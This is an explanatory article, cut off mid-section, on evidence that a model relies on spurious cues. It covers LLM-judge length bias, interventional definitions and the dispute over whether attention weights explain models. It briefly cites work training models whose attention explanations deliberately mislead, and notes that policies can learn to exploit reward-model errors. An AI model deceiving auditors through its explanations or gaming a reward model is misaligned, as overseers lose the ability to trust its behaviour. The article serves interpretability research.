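# What evidence shows that a model relies on a spurious cue

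## What it means for a model to rely on a spurious cue

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers in the example data. Nobody specifies the rule the model ends up following, and usually several rules would produce the match. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were in the other two corners, and the stars covered more pixels. Sorting by shape, area or position therefore gives the same answers, so testing on new pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned to sort by position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

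They also cite a medical case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

The token is a spurious cue, or shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right output in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Whether a feature has a proper bearing is a judgement about the task that more data will not settle. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define the term similarly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and concede that calling a signal spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

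Much of the evidence on spurious cues concerns judges and policies. A judge is a model that scores or compares answers. Many judges are general-purpose language models prompted to pick the better of two texts. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences. Developers use its scores to train another model, which can learn to repeat the mistakes that the reward model scores highly. A policy maps an observation, such as a camera image, to an action, such as braking.

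Length is the spurious cue that LLM judges are usually suspected of relying on. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs.

The classic example for policies comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its camera view includes the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recorded drives very well, but it is useless on the road because the light is an effect of braking and stays dark until the car brakes. Researchers call this kind of failure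 causal confusion. A second network, with the dashboard masked out of its view, also fits the recordings and drives well.

### Five claims that sound alike

"The judge is biased by length" can mean at least five things:

1. The cue correlates with the model's output.
2. An observer can read the cue from the model's internal values.
3. Changing the cue changes the output on this input.
4. Changing the cue changes the output across a stated population of inputs.
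5. The cue acts on the output through a particular internal route.

A model's outputs can correlate with a cue that the model doesn't use. If longer summaries tend to be better, any competent judge will tend to pick longer summaries, even if the judge ignores length. Similarly, a brake light on the dashboard correlates with a careful driver's braking even if the driver never looks at it.

A model can encode a cue without using it. Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal values. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a successful probe shows that the model uses the property. The models in the study learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with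 the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations on which the models were built. When the researchers replaced these with random starting values, accuracy on tense fell to around 60%.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the information a probe reads affects a model's answers. The study used a truthfulness probe on a language model that answers "True" or "False". It split the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, deleted small groups of them, and counted how many answers flipped. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe but ranked low for influence on the model's answer flipped 6% of answers. Deleting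 features that ranked high on both counts flipped up to 27%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little to do with what the model answered.

If deleting the token from one scan flips the diagnosis, the token had a causal effect on the diagnosis for that scan. But that might be one scan in ten thousand. Somebody deciding whether to deploy the classifier wants to know how often the token matters across the population of scans the classifier will be used on.

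Whether a cue affects a model's output is a separate question from how it does so internally. Zarei and colleagues also showed their judges the same two summaries in both orders. Order cannot affect which summary is better, yet judges who had to choose contradicted themselves by picking the same slot both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. Some of those flips are noise, since two of the four judges do not always repeat a verdict on an identical request. But in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the flips leaned toward the summary next to the article, which noise would not cause. This is good evidence, obtained without looking inside any model, that position matters across a population of summaries.

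### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

A model relies on a cue, in the sense that matters here, if its output would change, over a stated range of inputs, were someone to change the cue and hold everything else fixed. The notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Writing do(cue = 1) means that someone sets the cue to "present", overriding whatever would normally have determined it, and do(cue = 0) means that someone sets it to "absent". If f is the model's output (a score, or the probability of braking), the effect of the cue on one input x is

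> f(x; do(cue = 1)) − f(x; do(cue = 0))

and the effect over a population is the average of that difference across its members. An average can hide things. A judge that favours length in essays and brevity in chat may come out at zero while length sways it everywhere, so it is worth counting changed outputs as well.

Compare this with what a dataset offers for free, the average output on inputs that happen to have the cue minus the average output on inputs that happen to lack it:

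> E[f | cue = 1] − E[f | cue = 0]

Measuring this second quantity for the driving policy involves sorting recorded frames by whether the lamp is lit, but the frames with a lit lamp also contain the pedestrians and red lights. Measuring the do-version involves painting the lit lamp onto a frame of empty road.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show that a simple comparison of average scores can differ greatly from a feature's causal effect. They took film reviews and added typos to those that began with a vowel. The reward model they tested gives lower scores to text with typos, and there is no evident reason for the first letter to affect its scores. Yet the simple comparison showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added typos. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger effects for length than their causal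 estimate did, and they suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mostly an artefact of the simple method. This strong claim depends on having a language model rewrite answers and on the side effects of rewriting cancelling out.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation to define when a policy does not rely on a spurious cue. Here s stands for everything that ought to affect the action, and t for everything else. A policy is robust if its actions have the same probabilities under do(s, t) and do(s, t′) for any values of t and t′. As the paper points out, a policy that always does the same thing is robust by this definition, so robustness does not show that a policy is competent.

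Whether a model relies on a cue depends on the "stated range of inputs" in the definition. Suppose a driving policy brakes if it sees a pedestrian or a lit lamp. In recordings of a sensible human driver, the lamp is lit only when there is a pedestrian to brake for, so removing the lamp from those frames doesn't change what the policy does. Adding a lit lamp to a frame of an empty road makes the policy brake. Both results are correct for the inputs they cover, but a researcher who ran only the first test would approve a dangerous policy.

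The vocabulary for this is necessity and sufficiency, and Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give definitions for text. They define both terms for the true label; applied to a model's output they come to this. The probability of necessity looks at inputs that have the cue and get a certain output, and asks how often the output would change if the cue were different. The probability of sufficiency looks at inputs that lack the cue and get some other output, and asks how often adding the cue would produce the output in question. For the policy just described, and with recorded frames as the population, the lamp has a necessity of about zero and a sufficiency of one. A policy that brakes only when it sees both a pedestrian and a lit lamp has the opposite profile. (The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues use for planted cues, which are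 cues that researchers add to training data on purpose, is a measure of sufficiency.)

An attribute's average effect can also depend on which answers are included. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average over answers that already have the attribute from the average over those that don't, and find that the two can differ substantially, so neither is a neutral choice.

Tests on different inputs can also disagree. Joshi and colleagues studied models that predict whether one sentence follows from another and tend to predict yes when the two share most of their words. They tested one model on high-overlap pairs where the correct answer was no. It got 93.6% right on pairs from the benchmark it was trained on, but only 56.2% on a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also used grammar that is rare in the training data, such as passives, so the lower score reflects both the effect of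 shared words and the difficulty of unfamiliar sentences.

They also point out that researchers have used "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. One kind is irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name in a film review, which can be swapped without changing the verdict. The other kind is relevant, such as the word "not": removing it from a sentence often should change the prediction, and a model that ignored it would be broken. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears errs by treating the word as sufficient for that label.

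Lengthening an answer means adding words, which usually add content too, so do(length = long) is not yet a definite intervention. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested two versions of it on five judges. The first paired an answer with a padded copy, which a fair judge should call a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer), the judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.44. The second paired a complete answer with a copy cut off partway through, and every judge correctly preferred the longer one, in 88% to 100% of cases. Whether a judge prefers longer answers therefore depends on which set of pairs is used.

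### Two judges with the same total

Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs of answers. Judge Q responds to quality and picks the better answer 90% of the time. Judge L responds to length and picks the longer answer 66% of the time, whatever its quality.

Q picks the longer answer in 630 of the 700 pairs where the longer answer is better, and mistakenly picks it in 30 of the other 300. L picks the longer answer in 462 of the 700 and 198 of the 300.

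| | Longer is better (700 pairs) | Shorter is better (300 pairs) | Total picks of the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Q | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Judge L | 462 | 198 | 660 |

Judges Q and L both chose the longer answer 66% of the time, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. On the 300 pairs where the shorter answer is better, however, Q chose the longer one 30 times and L chose it 198 times. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) summarizes this comparison as the judge's accuracy where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy where the shorter is right. Q scores 90% − 90% = 0, and L scores 66% − 34% = 32 points.

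The 74% that Zarei and colleagues report is the first kind of figure, a total. When they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The drop could come from a judge like L, which had lost its cue, or from a judge like Q, if the longer drafts had been winning because they contained more.

Splitting the table requires pairs where the shorter answer is better, and sometimes there are hardly any. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, which leaves about eleven out of 1,530 for the right-hand column. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one, and the lawyers' preference for the excellent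 document dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers note that this still does not isolate length, because the longer rewrite may have contained more useful analysis.

Even the full table, with plenty of pairs in each column, cannot show that L relies on length. A judge H that always picks the answer with more headings could produce the same results. If the longer answer has more headings in 66% of pairs, both where it is better and where it is worse, H picks the longer answer 462 times out of 700 and 198 times out of 300. Its row and its score of 32 points are then identical to L's. But if a researcher adds plain filler to the shorter answer until it becomes the longer one, L's chance of picking that answer rises from 34% to 66%, while H's choice stays the same, so length has an effect of 32 points on L and none on H.

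H is a mildly exaggerated example. When Soumik gave five judges the same content with and without markdown formatting, four strongly preferred the formatted version. The table also doesn't fully rule out that Q relies on length. A judge that rewarded length and penalized repetition could also produce even results in a dataset where long answers repeat themselves.

Holding more things constant can rule out some alternative explanations, but not all of them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) looks only at pairs that human annotators called a tie. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the annotators were right, quality can't explain this preference, but headings, a confident tone, or any other unmeasured feature that correlates with length still could. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that grade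 the steps of mathematical solutions, makes the general point that the effect of length with correctness held fixed is a counterfactual quantity, which observed data alone do not directly provide.

Features correlated with length also cause problems in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against a reward model with an added penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The researchers define a feature's "linear reliance" as its weight in the best linear fit to the reward, and stress that it is a property of the reward model, the list of features and the dataset taken together. Linear reliance measures association, so a large weight on length does not amount to reliance in the do-sense.

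### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many methods for studying a model produce an explanation of its output, often a picture with the important parts highlighted. An explanation is faithful if it shows what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers keep confusing the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model was right.

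Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model did. So a measurable benefit to users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks right is a worse test, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

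A plausible explanation can wrongly convince people that a model does or doesn't rely on a spurious cue. A heatmap that highlights the lung will reassure a radiologist, and one that highlights the hospital token will convince an engineer who already suspects the token. Neither reaction is evidence of what the classifier computed. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

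### The kinds of evidence on offer

An attention map shows a model's attention weights, which are the share each position gets when the model averages information over positions. Language researchers embraced these maps when models built around attention arrived. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how that enthusiasm turned into a dispute over whether the maps explain anything. The maps are appealing because the weights are part of the model's computation. Some researchers even called attention inherently interpretable, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that needs testing like any other.

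A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. Saliency maps are popular with people who work on images, including medical images, and Adebayo and colleagues report that explanations of this kind are increasingly used to check for shortcuts.

Gaze agreement compares the regions that a model's map highlights with the places where a human expert looked. It appeals to people who train policies from human demonstrations because, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain, demonstrators look at what matters for the task, and an eye tracker records their gaze without extra effort on their part. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted too.

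All of these methods describe a model as it ran. The remaining methods change something and run it again. A counterfactual input is a copy of an input in which only the cue is different. People who audit judges and reward models favour this method, and they often have access only to inputs and outputs. Ablation removes or blanks part of the input or the model and measures the change in output. Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run of the model with the value from another and measures the change in output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside a network, use patching and ablation inside the model. They trust these methods because they are interventions and might reveal the route from the cue to the output.

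## The view that attention weights show what a model uses

How a model uses its attention weights determines what an attention map can show, so it helps to follow the calculation in one attention layer.

### From scores to output

For example, a network might decide whether a film review is negative. Its earlier layers turn the review into vectors (lists of numbers) h₁ to h_T, one for each word. Its last layer takes a single vector, however long the review is, which attention produces.

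1. The attention layer compares each vector h_t with another vector, the query, and gives it a score s_t. One common way is to multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the number of entries.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: a_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_j), where the sum runs over all the words. If two words score 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.
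3. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results: c = Σ a_t h_t.
4. The last layer turns c into a raw score for "negative", z = w·c + b. This raw score is the logit, and 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts it into a probability.

In a simple classifier, the query is a fixed vector that the network learns in training. In a question-answering network, the query encodes the question, so the same passage gets different weights for different questions.

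Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, repeat this calculation many times. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, and every position has its own query. Each head also computes two vectors from each position, a key used only for the scores and a value that goes into the sum. A position's weight is therefore computed separately from the value it multiplies.

### The case for reading the weights as reasons

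Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, whereas many explanation methods add a second calculation to estimate what the model did, and that estimate can be wrong. The network multiplies the vector at each position by its weight and adds up the results, so a position with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. The weights are also easy to read because none is negative and they add up to one. A weight of 0.4 looks like a 40% share of the decision.

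The weights can also suggest which cues to investigate. A researcher has to think of a cue before changing it to see how the output responds, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of candidates. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used attention in this way to audit networks that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. When they deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "mr", accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the classifiers still identified some occupations much more reliably for one gender than for the other, so something else in the text was standing in for the deleted words.

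To find it, they trained a network with an attention layer to guess gender from the scrubbed biographies and added up the weight each word received. The words with the most weight were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". All five make sense, and nobody had to guess them in advance. For every occupation, the occupation classifier trained on scrubbed text also gave "women" more weight than the one trained on full text did. They concluded that the classifier was probably using such words as proxies for gender.

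Practical evidence also supports this view. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The first time a model became uncertain during its reasoning, they inserted an enlarged crop of the image region that received the most attention. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across 28 model-benchmark pairs. The gain suggests that the attention weights were related to the question, since unrelated weights would be a poor guide to where to zoom in.

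But treating the weights as reasons also assumes that a position's weight tracks its effect on the output, and the four steps don't guarantee this.

### Where weight and influence part

Suppose the review has only two words, "film" and "dreadful", and set b to zero for simplicity. The last layer is linear, so the logit can be split up by word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write it as a weighted sum of the logits that each position's vector would give on its own:

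| Word | Attention weight | Logit from its vector alone | Amount supplied to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "dreadful" | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.69 |

The heatmap would show "film" nine times as strongly as "dreadful", yet "dreadful" supplies 0.60 of the 0.69, or 87%. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that the weight is only one of two factors in each product. The heatmap leaves out the other factor.

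Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. If the vector for "film" gave −0.5 on its own, the word would push the verdict away from "negative", but its weight would still be 0.9. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They removed the part of the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if that part had supported the answer. Confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes), these figures fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. So an attention heatmap that highlights the hospital tag on an X-ray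 could be highlighting something that counted against the diagnosis.

The biography audit has the same gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the network trained on scrubbed text gave "she" much more weight than the network trained on full text did, although the word never appeared in its training data. They suggest that the pretrained word representations it started from carried the gender signal. That may well be right, but the weight doesn't show how "she" affected the prediction. They also tested explicit gender words directly on classifiers trained on full text, by removing first names, swapping the other gender words for their counterparts and counting the predictions that changed. In the attention network, 4.6% changed. But their only evidence that "women" and "husband" act as proxies is the attention weights.

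### Comparing the weights with other measures of influence

An invented example shows that a word's attention weight can differ from its influence on the output. Two studies from 2019 tried to measure how often this happens in trained networks. Both used older networks, most of them built around recurrent layers, which process a text one word at a time.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on three kinds of task. The first was classifying texts into two groups: positive and negative film reviews, tweets with and without a harmful drug reaction, hockey and baseball posts, business and world news, and hospital discharge summaries with different diagnoses. The second was answering questions about a passage, and the third was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both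 directions, followed by one attention layer and a linear output layer. For comparison, they trained a much simpler encoder that transforms each word separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer.

"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The paper used two such measures. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when a word is deleted and the model is run again. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on whether two rankings put each pair of words in the same order. A τ of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

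| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the two classes. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings order about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. For the hockey and baseball posts, they agree on about 55% of pairs.

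Jain and Wallace concede that τ may be low partly because most words in a long text hardly matter, which makes their order arbitrary. But this should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Except on the sentence-pair task, those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, typically by more than 0.2. Noise also wouldn't explain why the simple encoder does so much better on the same texts. Jain and Wallace leave open that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words, which are the ones people notice in a heatmap.

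The simple encoder's results suggest that the problem arises when an encoder combines information from different words. The simple encoder's vector for "dreadful" depends on that word alone, so a weight on the vector is a weight on the word. In a BiLSTM, every vector also depends on the surrounding words, and potentially on the whole text. A heatmap shows each weight over the word at that position, but the information in the vector may have come from other words.

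This argument holds only if gradients and leave-one-out are reasonable measures of influence. Jain and Wallace decline to call either one ground truth, and they admit that how high the correlation "should" be is subjective. Leave-one-out is close to this report's definition of reliance, but it measures the effect of deleting a word, which can leave a text unlike anything in the training data.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

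Jain and Wallace also randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words while keeping the BiLSTM's word vectors fixed. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when the original weights were concentrated on one or two words. For one scathing film review, which the model gave a 1% probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006.

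Then they searched for the most misleading weights they could find. For weights a and output ŷ(a), the search looks for alternative weights a′ that

> maximise JSD(a′, a) subject to TVD(ŷ(a′), ŷ(a)) ≤ ε

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It runs from 0 to about 0.69, which it reaches when the two sets have no words in common. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. (The full version looks for several alternatives at once and also rewards them for differing from each other.)

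For a large share of texts, the search found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. In the scathing review, the original weights highlighted "waste", the alternative weights highlighted "was", and the probability stayed at 1%. The search was only slightly less successful on texts with one dominant weight. The clearest exception was discharge summaries that the model labelled as diabetic. In these, a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis, and moving the weight off them changed the output.

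Tutek and Šnajder explain why changing a BiLSTM's attention weights can have little effect on its output. If the vectors at four positions would give logits of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 on their own, any weighted average of these lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so the weights hardly matter. They found something close to this in an ordinary BiLSTM, where most words in an example review, taken alone, gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. They then trained a version whose vectors had to stay close to the words they came from. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy) on the IMDB reviews by 13 points in the ordinary network and by 43 points in the new one.

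The shuffling does not rule out that "waste" mattered to the verdict, because the BiLSTM may have spread the word's influence over every vector in the review before the attention step. Shuffling changes the weights but holds the vectors fixed, so it does not test reliance on a word, which concerns what happens when the word, and therefore the vectors, change.

In the two-word example, by contrast, the logit is 0.1a + 6(1 − a), where a is the weight on "film". Every value of a gives a different logit, so no other weights could produce the same output, and swapping the two weights would raise the logit from 0.69 to 5.41. The example would easily pass the shuffling test, but its heatmap would still highlight the wrong word. Showing that no other weights could produce the output therefore doesn't show that these weights rank the words correctly.

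The adversarial weights count against attention as an explanation only if we also assume that when one set of weights explains an output, no very different set can produce the same output. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) object in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that there are endless sets of weights to choose from, so it is no surprise that some of them match, and that nobody would have relied on those weights because the model never produces them. They instead trained models whose actual weights mislead. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might score the alternatives as unlikely and that one output can have several good explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter based a reply on similar grounds later that year. These objections don't apply to the low correlations, which concern the weights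 the model actually produced.

### Removing what the weights rank highest

Working independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier test to attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not how those vectors relate to the original words. This avoids the mixing problem, because a vector's importance doesn't depend on which words its information came from.

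They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings. Their basic model has two attention layers. The first combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second, which they tested, combines the sentence vectors into one for the document. To measure a sentence's importance, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to one again, and reran the final step. They compared the sentence with the highest weight to another picked at random.

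Here attention did fairly well. Removing the highest-weighted sentence nearly always changed the output more than removing the random one, and in the exceptions, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But even when the highest-weighted sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, removing either one often changed the output by nearly the same amount.

Across the four datasets, neither removal changed the model's decision for 84.2% to 89.6% of texts. For only 7.6% to 12.2%, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often repeated. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

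If that is right, the 84% to 90% figure is weak evidence against the view that attention weights show what a model uses. A document with three equally clear sentences would keep its label after losing any one of them, no matter how well the weights ranked them. The figure does count against the stronger claim that the decision depended on the brightest sentence in the heatmap.

The scaling-up also affects what the test measures. In the two-word example, removing "film" gives "dreadful" all the weight, and the logit jumps from 0.69 to 6. Removing "dreadful" lowers it to 0.1. Although "film" supplied only 0.09 of the logit, this test ranks it as the more important word because its large weight was diluting the other one. Neither removal flips the decision, since the logit stays above zero. Serrano and Smith scaled the weights because the document vector would otherwise shrink in a way that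 never occurred in training. But scaling also means that the amount a word contributes to the logit can differ from the effect of removing it.

To get around the repeated evidence, they removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there quickly, since it puts the items that matter first. They compared four orders:

- random
- by attention weight
- by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight
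- by the gradient multiplied by the weight

Removing words in order of attention weight often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but later than either order that used gradients. In each of the 16 models tested whose encoder mixes information between positions, the texts where the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than the attention order outnumbered those where the reverse happened by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In recurrent models that applied attention to all the words at once, the decision often changed only after most of the words had been removed, including long runs of words with very small weights.

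The encoder also mattered here. When each vector could draw only on its near neighbours, decisions flipped much sooner than in the recurrent models, and they flipped even sooner with no encoder. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their simple encoder, which came from different tests.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". If any other ranking keeps finding smaller sets of items that change the decision, the attention ranking has failed to put the decisive items first, so their argument holds even if gradients are not a correct measure of importance. The argument does assume that a change in the top answer is the right sign of importance, and they warn that this would not carry over to tasks such as translation, where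 almost any change alters the output.

### What carries over to transformers

Neither study tested a transformer, and both groups warned that other kinds of attention might behave differently. The reasons for their results don't all apply to transformers in the same form. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so a weight in a late layer applies to a vector that may already contain much of the text. The gap between weight and contribution is systematic.

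Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, a transformer language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, and to commas and full stops. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weight on the separator made little difference to BERT's predictions. This is because the separator's vector tended to be short in heads where its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of the two stayed small. For ordinary words there was almost no such relation (−0.06). Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one, even when the head has nothing to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues take their results to support the idea that the head then puts weight on the separator.

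Researchers now call such positions attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as positions that receive a large share of attention but contribute little, and finds them across architectures. Zhang and colleagues examined sinks in ten vision-language models. In four of these, a few image patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where sinks were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's attention output. When the researchers edited the keys of these patches so that the patches drew less attention, accuracy changed by at most three points.

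The heatmap changed far more than the answers did. Before the edit, the patch with the most attention never lay on the object the question was about. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object had not gained any attention, but the sinks no longer outranked it. This also qualifies the cropping result. For one model on one benchmark, crops chosen from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. Across the 28 pairings, cleaning raised the average gain from 2.9 to 4.1 points. Attention in these models does hold information about what matters for the question, but the highest weights in the raw map are a poor guide to it.

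Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the weights instead. In small language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, they added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which increased the attention on them by 16% to 24%. Prediction neither improved nor worsened in GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models. The larger LLaMA seemed to do slightly worse, and in a fourth model the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' edit, because the increase in attention was confirmed only over short distances, while the prediction results also cover long ones.

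Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector corrects for positions with large weights but short vectors. The result still doesn't fully show what a model uses, because a short vector can matter depending on its direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink vectors consistently point against those of meaningful words, and that this opposition affects a model's predictions even though the sink vectors are short.

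Some sinks do affect a model's predictions. In the three Gemma-4 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, most layers can attend only to nearby text and image patches, and a few patches again take most of the attention within the image. But these patches have vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, and the same edit changed the models' predictions, in one case substantially. The attention map shows a few bright patches away from the object in question in both Gemma-4 and the other models, so Zhang and colleagues had to measure the vectors and change the keys to find out which patches the model was using.

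## Replies in defence of attention, and models that hide a cue from it

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the low correlations between attention and other measures of importance convincing, but objected to the swapped weights and to the inference that attention explains nothing because very different weights would have given the same output.

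### Two arguments

They argue, first, that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. A trained network computes these weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace broke this connection by searching for new weights separately for each text. People treat attention as an explanation because the network learned to put its weight where it did, but no network had learned to produce the substitute weights.

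The second argument is that an explanation does not have to be unique. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the network can reach the same verdict with many different attention weightings. The existence of these alternatives does not make the weighting it did use a false explanation.

The first argument is sound, and it sets a fairer challenge, which is to train a whole network to mislead instead of editing the attention weights of an ordinary one. The second is a weaker defence than it seems. An auditor who sees "waste" highlighted on a heatmap wants to know whether the verdict would change without "waste". If many other weightings would have produced the same verdict, the auditor can't tell from the weighting alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter more or less concede this. They accept that if explaining a model strictly means understanding how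 its inputs lead to its outputs, attention analysis fails for a model that can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction.

### Four tests

They then proposed four tests and ran them on binary tasks from Jain and Wallace's paper, with the same kind of BiLSTM.

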